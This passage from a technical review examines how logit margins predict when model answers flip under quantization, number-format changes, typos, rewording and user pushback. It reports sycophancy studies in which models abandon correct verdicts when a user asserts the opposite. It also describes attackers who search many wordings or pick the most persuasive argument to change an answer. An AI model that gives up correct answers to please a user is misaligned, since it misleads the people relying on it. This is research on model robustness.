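AUROC also measures this link. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped answer had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. It was 0.927 for the reward models. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports 0.91 for a 421-million-parameter decision model rounded to 4 bits. Rane found values between 0.90 and 0.97 for ResNet-50, depending on the conversion method. In one of the ResNet-50 flips, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the converted network ranked "cocker spaniel" first.

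Some of Rane's results also support the assumption that the changes are largely random. The 8-bit methods use a sample of images to decide how to round. When Rane converted ResNet-50 twice with the same method but different samples, the two versions disagreed on 3.4% of images, almost as many as the 4.1% on which the converted network disagreed with the original.

*Sirius-Tiamat* found that the same compression changed more answers on unfamiliar questions, where margins were smaller, as expected if small margins make answers fragile. On questions similar to the decision model's training data, the median margin was 5.7, and rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of answers. On questions from public benchmarks, the median margin was 0.7, and the same rounding changed 21.4%. A developer who tests a compressed model only on familiar questions may therefore greatly underestimate how often its answers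 will change in use.

### Predicting how many answers will flip

The noise model is less accurate about the total number of flips. It predicted too many in all 30 reward-model tests. For one 3-billion-parameter model, it predicted that 5.2% of decisions would flip, but only 2.1% did. Shewale and colleagues estimated s on a separate set of comparisons, so this was a fair test of the formula.

They leave the excess unexplained. One possible reason is that the noise is smaller where the margin is small. In the smallest model, for example, one rounding method shrank margins by about 41% on a set of maths problems. That turns a margin of 10 into 5.9 and a margin of 0.5 into about 0.3. Neither answer flips, but the large change in the first margin raises the estimate of s for every answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because a formula that allowed for shrinkage predicted flips better in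 only 17 of the 30 tests.

The normal distribution also adds nothing to the ranking. Φ(−m/s) always falls as m rises, so it puts a model's answers in the same order as the margin itself. Counting the flips in a sample of 200 comparisons gave a more accurate estimate of the overall flip rate, with an average error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.4 for the formula.

The formula was more useful when the sample and the new questions came from different datasets. When Shewale and colleagues used a general benchmark to predict flips on maths problems written to mislead the model, the formula was off by 0.6 points on average and the simple count by 3.4. Using the count means assuming that flips will be as common in the new questions as in the sample, whereas the formula accounts for a different mix of margins. But a logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well, so the advantage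 comes from using the margin rather than from the normal distribution.

Shewale and colleagues also tested three chat models that judged which of two answers was better by replying "A" or "B". Here the margin is a difference between token logits. The formula predicted too few flips in two of six tests, so its prediction is not a safe upper limit for token logits. In the worst case, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%. Many of the flips had margins between 3s and 5s, where a normal distribution predicts almost none.

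### How one near-tie can change a whole text

A language model chooses a new token at every step, so even a small chance of a flip adds up over a long answer. Du and colleagues ran the same models in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. FP16 stores numbers of ordinary size more precisely. In both formats, the models used greedy decoding, always choosing the token with the highest logit. People often treat this method as fully repeatable.

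TinyLlama-1.1B, a small model, wrote different text in BF16 and FP16 for 59 of 100 maths questions. Across the models and tasks tested, the share of questions with different text ranged from 49% to 100%. As with compression, accuracy did not reflect many of these changes. Qwen2.5-3B got 27 of 100 maths questions right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 19 questions changed between right and wrong.

Du and colleagues then examined TinyLlama's margins at the first token where the two texts differed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens had exactly the same logit. In the texts that stayed identical, the median margin at the tokens chosen for comparison was 5.9. The numerical error just before the model's final layer was about the same size in both groups, so the margin distinguished them.

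In the other 29 cases, the margin was above 0.001, the threshold that Du and colleagues use for a near-tie. They attribute these cases to errors that built up earlier in the model. But the threshold is far below the typical noise in a margin, which they estimate at about 0.037. The average margin across all 59 cases was 0.039, which implies an average of about 0.08 for the 29 without an exact tie. BF16 can't represent differences smaller than 0.0625 between numbers from 8 to 16, so these margins were probably small too.

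The noise model shows how such small errors can affect so many texts. With s = 0.037, a token with a margin of 0.1 has only a 0.35% chance of flipping. If every token in a 256-token text had that chance, about 59% of texts would change. Real texts have a few near-ties among many safe tokens, but one flip is enough to change the text. After that, the model continues a different text, so later tokens can differ even where neither version has a small margin.

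Du and colleagues also tested whether near-ties cause the differences by recalculating the final layer in a more precise 32-bit format whenever the margin was below 0.001. This raised the number of identical texts from 41 to 63 out of 100. Recalculating the final layer at every token took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary decoding and produced only 60 identical texts, because it also changed choices that had been the same in both formats. Correcting only the closest choices removed many of the differences, which is stronger evidence that near-ties cause them than a correlation between margins and flips.

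### Why heavy damage breaks the link

Before running his main experiments, Rane registered a prediction that a small margin would identify flips with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in every standard 8-bit conversion of four image classifiers. He measured margins between probabilities, not logits. The ranges below cover the different conversion methods:

| Network | Decisions that changed | Change in accuracy (points) | AUROC |
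|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.4% to 8.1% | −0.2 to −1.9 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| DeiT tiny | 3.7% to 9.7% | −0.1 to −0.8 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| MobileNetV3 | 10.2% to 73.1% | −2.6 to −55.4 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| EfficientNet | 17.0% to 98.1% | −9.3 to −84.3 | 0.63 to 0.84 |

The prediction held for the two networks that kept most of their accuracy and failed for the other two. Rane concludes that the margin predicts which answers a conversion will change, but only when the network keeps most of its accuracy.

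The noise model explains part of this. With s = 0.5, an answer with a margin of 1 has a 2.3% chance of flipping, and an answer with a margin of 5 has practically none. With s = 10, the chances are 46% and 31%, so the answer with the smaller margin is still more likely to flip, but only about 1.5 times as likely.

However, the formula Φ(−m/s) never predicts more than a 50% chance that a decision will change, so it cannot explain the worst results, such as a conversion of EfficientNet that changed 98% of its decisions. One reason is that the formula leaves out the number of classes. EfficientNet chooses among 1,000, so if a conversion made its scores completely random, the original first choice would stay first only about once in 1,000 times, whatever its margin had been.

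The formula also leaves out bias. If compression shifts a margin by b on average, the chance of a flip becomes Φ(−(m + b)/s). For a margin of 2 with s = 0.5, changing b from 0 to −2 raises that chance from 0.003% to 50%. A shift that is the same for every answer doesn't change which answers are most likely to flip. But if compression lowers margins more on some kinds of question than others, an answer with a large margin may be more likely to flip than one with a small margin.

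The language-model results also fit this account. Dutta and colleagues found that the 8-bit method SmoothQuant changed 36% of Yi-34B-chat's right answers on MMLU and 55% of its wrong ones. The milder 4-bit bitsandbytes method changed 6% and 19%. Wrong answers were therefore about three times as likely as right ones to change under bitsandbytes but only 1.5 times as likely under SmoothQuant, so the larger margins of right answers gave much less protection under SmoothQuant. When Du and colleagues rounded all of TinyLlama's linear layers to 8 bits, correcting near-ties raised the share of identical texts by only one percentage point, compared with 22 before.

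The type of compression matters as well as its strength. *Sirius-Tiamat* used margins to predict how often held-out answers would flip. The predictions were within 1.1 percentage points of the actual rate for rounding, but off by up to 9.0 points for methods that removed parts of the model, such as whole layers. Removing a layer takes out a step of the computation, and there is no reason to expect the resulting errors to average zero.

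The noise model is therefore reasonable when the changes are small compared with typical margins, average close to zero and are similar across questions. A large fall in accuracy is a clear sign that these conditions do not hold. Stable accuracy is weaker evidence that they do, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

Even when a model is too badly damaged for margins to predict which answers will change, they can help detect the damage. Rane selected the 200 training images with the smallest margins before converting any models. At least one of these images changed its predicted label in each of the 40 image-classifier conversions that altered 0.5% or more of decisions on the full test, including the badly damaged ones. The selected images were also much more sensitive than random ones. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50 changed the predicted labels of 51 of them, compared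 with 10 of 200 images chosen at random.

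## What does a margin say about changes to the question?

When someone mistypes or rewords a question, answers with small margins are the most likely to change. Answers with large margins usually stay the same, though this isn't guaranteed. Changes to a question differ from compression because people can choose them. A typo is more or less random, but a user who argues for the opposite answer pushes the scores toward that answer, and an attacker can try thousands of wordings and keep one that changes the answer.

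### Typing errors

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,360 French multiple-choice questions from seven tasks, including reading comprehension and mathematics. Each question had a light and a heavy edit, with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. The light edit changed 2.5% of the words when apostrophes were removed and 5% for the other two types. The heavy edit kept these changes and added as many again.

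Heavy edits lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points but changed 4.5% to 11.5% of answers. In Qwen3-8B, for example, 3.4% of answers went from right to wrong, 1.6% went from wrong to right, and 0.8% went from one wrong answer to another.

To find out which answers were fragile, Yu and colleagues took the questions that each model had originally answered correctly. They sorted them by the probability margin between the top two options and divided them into quarters. Their counts imply the following rates of change from right to wrong:

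| Model | Quarter with smallest margins, light edits | Same quarter, heavy edits | Other three quarters, light edits | Other three quarters, heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 15.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.7% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.1% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.4% | 21.6% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7% | 15.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.5% | 11.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

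In five of the models, between 83% and 97% of the harmful flips came from the quarter of answers with the smallest margins. Even in that quarter, most answers did not flip, so a small margin means that an answer is more likely to change, but not that it will.

Gemma-3-4B, the smallest and least accurate model, is the exception. Only 63% of its harmful flips under heavy edits came from the quarter of questions with the smallest margins. In every model except Qwen3-32B, this share was lower for heavy edits than for light ones. Similarly, margins predicted flips less well as compression did more damage.

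The quarters mix all seven tasks, which makes the link harder to interpret. Qwen3-14B got about 94% of the reading questions right but only about half of the product-review ratings. If the review questions have both smaller margins and more flips, some of the concentration comes from differences between tasks rather than between questions within a task.

Edits can also change how often answers with a given confidence are right. Among answers that Qwen3-14B gave with 40% to 50% confidence, mean confidence was near 46% for both the original and the heavily edited questions, but accuracy was 50.9% on the originals and 33.6% on the edited versions. Yu and colleagues regrouped the answers by confidence after the edits, so the two accuracy figures describe different sets of questions. Typos may have lowered the model's confidence in some answers enough to bring them into this range, and those answers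 may have been wrong more often than the ones already there.

This band is unusual. The temperature that best calibrated Qwen3-14B was 1.22 on both the original and the heavily edited questions. In all six models, a temperature fitted to original questions also reduced calibration error on edited ones, for example from 16.6 to 3.1 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B. The typos therefore left the overall relation between confidence and accuracy largely intact, though they shifted it in some narrow ranges.

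Small edits can also lower the accuracy of larger commercial models. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), changes such as typos and extra spaces lowered average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests by 3.2 points in Claude 4.5 Opus and 5.5 points in GPT-5. When another language model reworded the questions, accuracy fell by 5.0 points in GPT-5 but only 0.1 in Claude, and most of the open models scored slightly higher.

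Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much a model's pattern of right and wrong answers depends on wording. If a model answers a question correctly under a share p of the wordings, the variance for that question is p(1 − p). Averaging this over all questions gives the part of the total variance that comes from wording. For some models, this part was as much as half of the total. For example, wording would account for half of the variance in a model with 80% accuracy if it got 64% of questions right under every wording, 4% wrong under every wording, and the other 32% right under half of the wordings. A test with only one wording would not show which questions were in the last group.

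### Questions rewritten in six ways

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured the gold margin on the logits of the answer letters. They rewrote each of 500 questions from the MMLU exam in six ways, such as adding irrelevant information or changing the sentence structure. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. Qwen3-32B got 8.1% of the rewritten versions wrong, and Gemma 4 31B got 7.2% wrong.

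The original gold margin predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.869 in Qwen and 0.787 in Gemma. All six versions of a question share the same original margin, so even a better measurement of it could not show which versions will fail. Of the 93 questions on which Qwen failed at least once, 92 also had a version that it answered correctly.

To tell the versions apart, Hu and colleagues measured the difference between the model's internal states for the original and rewritten questions after layer 52 of 64, and how much that difference grew by layer 54. Combining these two measurements with the margin raised AUROC to 0.953 in Qwen. A similar combination reached 0.910 in Gemma.

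These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same collection of questions. For Qwen on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.926, while the margin alone reached 0.956. Only 15 of the 604 rewrites failed there, so neither figure is precise. The combined score also requires running the rewritten question through most of the model. Finishing the run would show whether the answer had changed, so the score is better for explaining flips than for predicting them.

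Some of the rewrites may have changed the question's meaning. Hu and colleagues used an AI system to check 600 rewrites, and it rejected every example of three of the six types. But changes in meaning probably don't explain most of the failures, since Qwen failed on 8.6% of the rewrites that passed the check and 7.4% of those that did not.

The order of the options can also affect whether a rewrite causes a failure. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen another set of ReClor questions with the options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. A researcher who tests only one order could wrongly conclude that a wording is safe.

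### Mathematics problems

Flips appear to be much more common when a model has to write out a solution. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made small changes to 677 school mathematics problems, either replacing the characters' names or reformatting numbers, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the edited version.

| Model | Names changed | Number format changed | All problems |
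|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

The number-format results need some caution. Since a flip requires a correct original answer, Mistral must have solved at least 63% of those originals and at most 37% of the edited versions. Scoring could explain part of this drop, which is surprisingly large for such a small edit. If a question contains "5 dollars", a model may write its answer as "18 dollars", and a program that checks for "18" might mark that wrong. The name edits avoid this problem, and they still changed between 18% and 27% of the results. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be more stable.

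Han and colleagues do not report answer margins, and it isn't obvious which margin they should use. A written solution has a margin at every token, and a near-tie at an early token can change everything after it, as it did when the same model ran in two number formats. The final number may then be wrong and still have a large margin. Comparing the model's internal predictions on the original and edited problems identified flips with an AUROC of at most 0.679.

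### Pushback in conversation

A user can also push back on an answer after the model has given it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses a method called SycoLens to separate the effect of pushback from the model's ordinary inconsistency. SycoLens replays a conversation containing a question, the model's answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. As a control, it also replays the conversation without the pushback. The effect is the share of answers that change with the pushback minus the share that change without it.

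Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models. Most replays used 240 short stories in which the model judged whether an action was morally wrong or acceptable. They couldn't see the models' logits, so they asked each model about each story 21 times. They counted a model as certain about a story if all 21 answers agreed, and as near its boundary if at least four disagreed with the majority.

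In one line of pushback, the user said they were "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict. Across ten of the models, its effect was about 40 percentage points larger on stories near the boundary than on stories where the model was certain. But for the three models it affected most, 53% to 61% of the total effect came from stories where the model was certain.

Both findings can be true because most stories were in the certain group, as the results for Claude Sonnet 5 illustrate. The number of certain stories and the middle row of the table are approximate because they are back-calculated from the reported averages and shares.

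| Sampled answers | Stories | Average effect (points) | Contribution to the overall effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 agreed | about 212 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| One to three disagreed | about 18 | about 83 | 6.3 |
| Four or more disagreed | 10 | 91.7 | 3.8 |
| All stories | 240 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Stories near the boundary were about five times as sensitive to pushback as stories the model was certain about, but there were about 21 times as many of the latter. The 91.7-point effect is more relevant than the 25.5-point average to someone asking about a single difficult case. To reduce the total number of changed answers, the stories the model was certain about matter most.

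The same result can arise even if pushback shifts every margin by the same amount. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of the model's original answer by 3. If the original margin was 1, the chance of the opposite answer rises from 27% to 88%. If the original margin was 5, the chance rises from 0.7% to 12%. With 10 questions at a margin of 1 and 200 at a margin of 5, we would expect about 6 extra changed answers from the first group and 22 from the second.

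The label "certain" also covers a wide range of margins. If a model gives one answer with 97% probability, all 21 samples will agree more than half the time, even though the log-odds of that answer are only about 3.5. Sampling 21 times can't reliably distinguish it from an answer with log-odds of 10, which would be much harder to change.

The certain stories were still far more fragile than the large-margin answers in the French study, where heavy edits turned fewer than 1% of the answers outside the smallest-margin quarter from right to wrong in five of the six models. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. A plausible reason for the gap is that a typo may help or hurt the model's original answer, whereas a user who asserts the opposite verdict consistently pushes against it. The random-noise model of compression leaves out this kind of bias.

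The type of pushback also mattered. Asserting the opposite verdict changed GPT-5 mini's answers by 38.1 points, while "I don't think your answer is right" changed them by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the assertion had the smaller effect, 13.1 points compared with 21.7. A model's ranking under one type was almost unrelated to its ranking under the other (average correlation −0.01). The original margin is the same in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference.

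A close decision does not always change, either. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers in response to either of these lines, even on stories near its boundary. GPT-6 Astra changed only 2 answers in 24,000 replays of its initial answers.

The moral stories have no agreed correct answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems to see whether pushback made models more accurate. When a user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 points more often than right ones, often after redoing the calculation. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Both models would have high flip rates, but a low margin on a wrong answer can be useful because it makes the answer easier to correct.

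### When someone chooses the change

Hu and colleagues' results also show how much the failure rate depends on how the rewrite is chosen. Qwen failed on 8.1% of the rewritten questions, which is the risk from a rewrite picked at random. But someone who could try all six versions of each question could make Qwen fail on 93 of the 399 questions, or 23.3%. That figure would have been about 40% if failures had been independent, but they clustered on the same questions, as one would expect if some questions have small margins.

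*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger challenge. After a model had answered an MMLU question correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. When the model itself had written the arguments, flip rates ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then collected arguments from several models and used the most effective one for each question, which raised flip rates by up to 23.6 percentage points. A flip rate for ordinary arguments can therefore greatly underestimate the rate for the most effective ones. The study did not measure margins, so it doesn't show how large a margin is needed to withstand such arguments.

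The number of possible versions of a question grows very quickly with the number of typos. Suppose a question contains 30 words that can have a typo, and each has four letters that could be replaced by any of six neighbouring keys. There are 720 versions with one typo. If 1% of them change the answer, a random typo is harmless 99% of the time, but an attacker still has about seven that work. A developer could test all 720, but there are more than a trillion versions with one typo in each of five words, so ruling out a changed answer among them requires a mathematical guarantee.

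### A guarantee based on the margin

Such a guarantee exists if there is a limit on how quickly the margin can change. Write g(x) for the logit of the model's chosen answer minus the logit of a rival when the input is x. The original margin is g(x) = m, which is positive. Suppose that g never changes by more than K per unit of distance between inputs. Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant. If the edited input x′ is at a distance d from the original, then

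g(x′) ≥ m − K × d

The chosen answer stays ahead as long as the right-hand side is positive, so no change smaller than m/K can flip the answer. With m = 2 and K = 4, the limit is 0.5. At a distance of 0.4, the margin can fall by at most 1.6, which leaves at least 0.4. At a distance of 0.6, the bound allows a fall of 2.4, which would be enough to flip the answer, but there may be no change that does so. If there are several rivals, each has its own limit, and the smallest one applies.

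A large margin on its own proves little, because the guaranteed distance also depends on K. A model with a margin of 10 and K = 100 has a guaranteed distance of 0.1, one fifth that of the model with a margin of 2.

### Why the guarantee is of little use for language models

The first difficulty is finding K. Testing can only show that K is at least a certain size. If the margin changes by at most 4 per unit of distance in 1,000 tests, the next test may still produce a change of 10. Multiplying together an upper limit for each layer gives an upper limit for K, but the product can be enormous. If each of 64 layers could at most double a difference, the product would be 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. With a margin of 2, the guaranteed distance would be about 10⁻¹⁹.

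The true K may be far smaller, because a single change is unlikely to grow by the maximum amount in every layer. Hu and colleagues saw differences between inputs grow in some parts of the model and shrink in others. They warn that the growth they measured is specific to one pair of inputs and is not a Lipschitz constant. K must bound the growth for every possible pair to guarantee anything.

The slope of the margin at the original input is much easier to calculate than K, but it is a poor substitute. Hu and colleagues used the slope at the middle of Qwen to estimate how much each rewrite would change the margin. This estimate predicted failures with an AUROC of only 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the original margin alone. A slope describes the effect of very small changes, and a new wording may move the model's state too far for the estimate to be accurate.

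A second difficulty is that researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. For images, they can compare the brightness of each pixel. For text, they could count the changed characters or words, but adding the word "not" may reverse the correct answer, while a paraphrase may replace every word and leave the answer the same.

A distance measured in changed words is also always a whole number, so a limit of 0.5 covers no edits. The margin would have to be larger than K to cover every one-word edit. But a good model needs to respond strongly to some small edits. In Gardner and colleagues' input contrast set, replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" reverses the correct answer. If that edit moves a model's margin for "true" from 5 to −5, K must be at least 10 / 2 = 5, because two words changed. The guarantee then covers only edits of less than 5 / 5 = 1 word, so it covers none.

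A more useful measure of distance would put paraphrases close together and changes of meaning far apart. Romanou and colleagues compared texts by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists were. This can help find rewrites that went badly wrong, but two sentences that differ only by "not" may still look similar. An exact measure would have to recognise every change that affects the correct answer, which would require solving much of the problem the language model is supposed to solve.

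### Where margins do track distance

In some image classifiers, the margin is a good guide to how large a change is needed to flip the label, even when K is unknown. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call this property margin consistency. A classifier is margin-consistent if images with larger logit margins are always further from the nearest image that would get a different label. For a given size of change, a cutoff on the margin then separates the images whose labels can be flipped from those whose labels can't.

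In adversarial training, developers deliberately alter images to cause mistakes and train the model to classify them correctly. In tests on two standard sets of small images, most classifiers trained this way showed a strong correlation between the logit margin and the estimated size of the smallest change to an image that would flip the classifier's decision. Developers could therefore use the margin to identify fragile decisions without a slow search for a successful attack on each image.

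Some classifiers were not consistent enough for this to work. The bound suggests how that can happen. Suppose one image has a margin of 2 that falls by 4 per unit of distance in the most damaging direction, so a change of 0.5 would flip its classification. A second image with a margin of 3 that falls by 12 per unit would flip after a change of 0.25, despite its larger margin. For such classifiers, Ngnawé and colleagues used the model's internal features to train a separate estimate of the distance.

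Even a strong correlation doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image. An attack can find a flip at a certain distance, but failing to find a closer one doesn't prove that none exists.

Language models lack an agreed measure of distance between inputs and, usually, training against the full range of changes an attacker could make, both of which help in the image case. The margin can still help a developer decide which answers to check for sensitivity to typos or rewording, especially if the developer has tested it on similar edits. But no margin is known to be large enough to prevent someone from changing the answer by deliberately rewording the question.

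## Can margins be compared across tasks and models?

Raw margins are usually not comparable across tasks or models. Answers with margins above 3 might stay the same under most typos on one task, but that cutoff may be far too low on another. The size of a margin depends partly on which wrong answers the researcher supplies, the kinds of token in the answer and how large the model's logits generally are. Several adjustments remove some of these influences, but each also narrows the range of questions the result can be used to answer.

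### Margins by task

No published table seems to give raw margins for grammar, factual recall, multiple choice, arithmetic and code using a single method. Existing measurements compare different things.

Fan and colleagues measured gold margins against the whole vocabulary at every token of the reference answers to eight scientific tasks. They did this at two sizes, 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, for ordinary Qwen3 models and for Continuum-LM, a modified version that runs each layer's computation several times in smaller steps. They plot the distributions but don't state the average margins as numbers. They do give numbers for accuracy, the share of answers that were completely correct:

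| Task | Model size | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Accuracy, Continuum-LM | Difference in margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the product of a reaction | 0.6B | 17.1% | 37.0% | Visible shift upwards |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | 1.7B | 29.1% | 54.7% | Pronounced shift upwards |
| Turning a description into a material's structure | 0.6B | 3.4% | 22.1% | Clearest shift at this size |
| Average of all eight tasks | 0.6B | 10.1% | 17.8% | Higher mean on all eight, but large overlap on most |
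| Average of all eight tasks | 1.7B | 13.4% | 24.3% | Higher mean on all eight, with clearer separation |

Within one task, this comparison of the two models is fair because both score the same reference answers with the same vocabulary. The cause of the larger margins is less certain. Continuum-LM had 100,000 extra steps of general training that the ordinary Qwen3 models apparently lacked, and extra training can make all of a model's logits larger. But larger logits alone would not have improved accuracy, so they can't be the whole explanation.

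Comparing one of these tasks with another is much harder. The answers include strings of chemical symbols, numbers, protein labels and structured descriptions, and some of these contain many more predictable tokens than others. If each token in a 50-token answer independently has a 97% chance of ranking first, all 50 rank first only 22% of the time. A task can therefore have large positive margins at almost every token and still have low accuracy.

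Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, give numbers for twelve small tasks in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. These numbers are changes in a logit difference, not ordinary margins. The researchers restricted the model's internal signal to directions associated with a chosen set of components and measured how much the logit difference in favour of the target token rose. These are the results for eight of the tasks:

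| Task | Change with nine components that all tasks share | Change with 22 random components |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (which person received something) | +0.86 | −0.56 |
| Greater-Than (comparing numbers) | +0.99 | −0.30 |
| Person and country | +1.25 | −0.56 |
| Coloured objects | +1.34 | +0.12 |
| Country and capital | +1.47 | −0.78 |
| Subject–verb agreement | +1.79 | −0.38 |
| Gendered pronoun | +1.82 | −0.61 |
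| Gender bias | +4.51 | −1.63 |

One logit doesn't represent the same amount of change in the gender-bias task as in Greater-Than. The nine shared components appear to matter more than four times as much for gender bias, but the random components also moved the gender-bias score about five times as far as the Greater-Than score. Part of the gap is therefore probably because the gender-bias score moves more easily.

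Methods can differ even within a single study. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested grammar and arithmetic in five models. After "The keys on the cabinet", they subtracted the logit of "is", the one obvious mistake, from that of "are". A sum such as 2 × 1 + 3 has no single obvious wrong answer, so the margin will depend on whether 5 is compared with 6 or 90.

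They also score only the first token of longer answers, which can cover more of the answer in some models than in others. One of their word problems has the answer 18. Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits, so its first token is "1", which also begins 10, 15 and 172. Llama 3.1 represents 18 as one token. The margin is therefore for the whole answer in Llama 3.1 but only for the first digit in Qwen3.

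### How close the alternatives are, and how many there are

A margin depends on the rival answer as well as the correct one. If the correct answer has a logit of 5.0, its margin is 0.4 against a rival at 4.6, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. Against a rival at 1.0, the margin is 4.0 and the odds are about 55 to 1. A history test that offers neighbouring years will therefore tend to give smaller margins than a geography test that offers capitals from other continents, even if the model knows both subjects equally well.

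Adding alternatives also tends to lower the gold margin. If the rivals' logits are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the chance that all n of them fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, which determines the average value of the highest one. For three rivals, that average is 3 / (2√π), or about 0.85.

| Number of rivals | Average logit of the strongest rival | Average gold margin if the correct logit is 3 |
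|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.24 |

If the rivals' logits are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, going from 3 rivals to 10 lowers the average margin by 0.69, even though the correct answer's logit is unchanged. With a standard deviation of 2, the margin falls by 1.38. Real alternatives aren't independent, and ten versions of the same mistake may lower the margin hardly more than one does. But adding rivals can never raise the margin, so a margin against three listed options should not be compared with one against the whole vocabulary, such as those of Fan and colleagues.

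### Kinds of token

The average margin over a text also depends on the mix of tokens in it. Suppose a model has an average margin of 8 on spaces and punctuation and 2 on everything else, in every text it reads. Its average is 2.6 on a text where 10% of the tokens are spaces and punctuation, and 5.0 on a text where 50% are. The second text looks much easier only because it has a larger share of spaces and punctuation.

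Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, found that this kind of mixture can reverse a conclusion. They examined a common test of which layers of a model matter for mathematics, in which researchers disturb either the early or the late layers and compare how much accuracy falls on maths solutions and on encyclopedia articles. Suppose disturbing the early layers lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on maths and 4 on the encyclopedia, an extra loss of 6 on maths. If disturbing the late layers causes an extra loss of only 2, the difference is +4, and a researcher may conclude that the early layers matter especially for maths.

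Li and colleagues disturbed a third of the layers at a time by moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average. They then tested the model's prediction of the token three places ahead. The figures below are differences of this kind, in percentage points:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of whitespace tokens, maths | 8.1% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Share of whitespace tokens, encyclopedia | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
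| Difference, all tokens | +2.5 | +4.3 | +4.2 |
| Difference, whitespace only | +51.8 | +82.2 | +71.6 |
| Difference, content words only | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Difference, everything except whitespace | −2.5 | −3.3 | −1.3 |

The early layers appeared important for maths only because of whitespace. When the researchers disturbed the late layers, the models predicted a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths solutions, whatever the correct token was. This raised their accuracy on spaces from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, so the disturbance looked beneficial.

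The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues used gold margins instead of accuracy. Across three models and two prediction distances, all six whitespace results were positive, from +1.23 to +3.37 logits, and five of the six results for content words were negative. The sixth was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An average over all tokens can therefore have the opposite sign from the result for the words a researcher cares about. These figures describe how a disturbance changes margins, so they don't show whether models normally have larger margins on spaces than on words.

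One solution is to calculate the average for each kind of token and combine the averages in the same proportions for both texts. With 30% spaces and punctuation, the two texts in the first example would both average 3.8. The result still depends on the proportions chosen. For Gemma, it was −1.3 points without whitespace but +0.7 with the encyclopedia's mixture, in which only 2.7% of tokens are whitespace. Leaving out whitespace would also be a mistake in computer code, where indentation can change what a program does.

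### The scale of the logits

Two models can give the same answer to every question but have very different margins, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the margins without changing the ranking of the answers. For example, on the city-population questions discussed earlier, a margin of 3 was much better evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B than in Gemma 3 12B.

The scale can also differ between tasks within one model. If training has pushed a model towards extreme scores on multiple-choice exams but not on translations, its exam answers will have larger margins without being more reliable. A single temperature for the whole model can't correct this, because the two tasks need different ones.

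### Comparing small models with large ones

Developers often want to predict a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which such predictions become difficult, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For one family, Pythia, they tested eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight stages of training.

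They followed each question through the steps that turn a model's output into a mark:

1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability, without regard to the other options.
2. The exponential of this number is the answer's probability among all possible texts.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct answer's share of that total.
4. The model gets the question right if no other option has a larger share.

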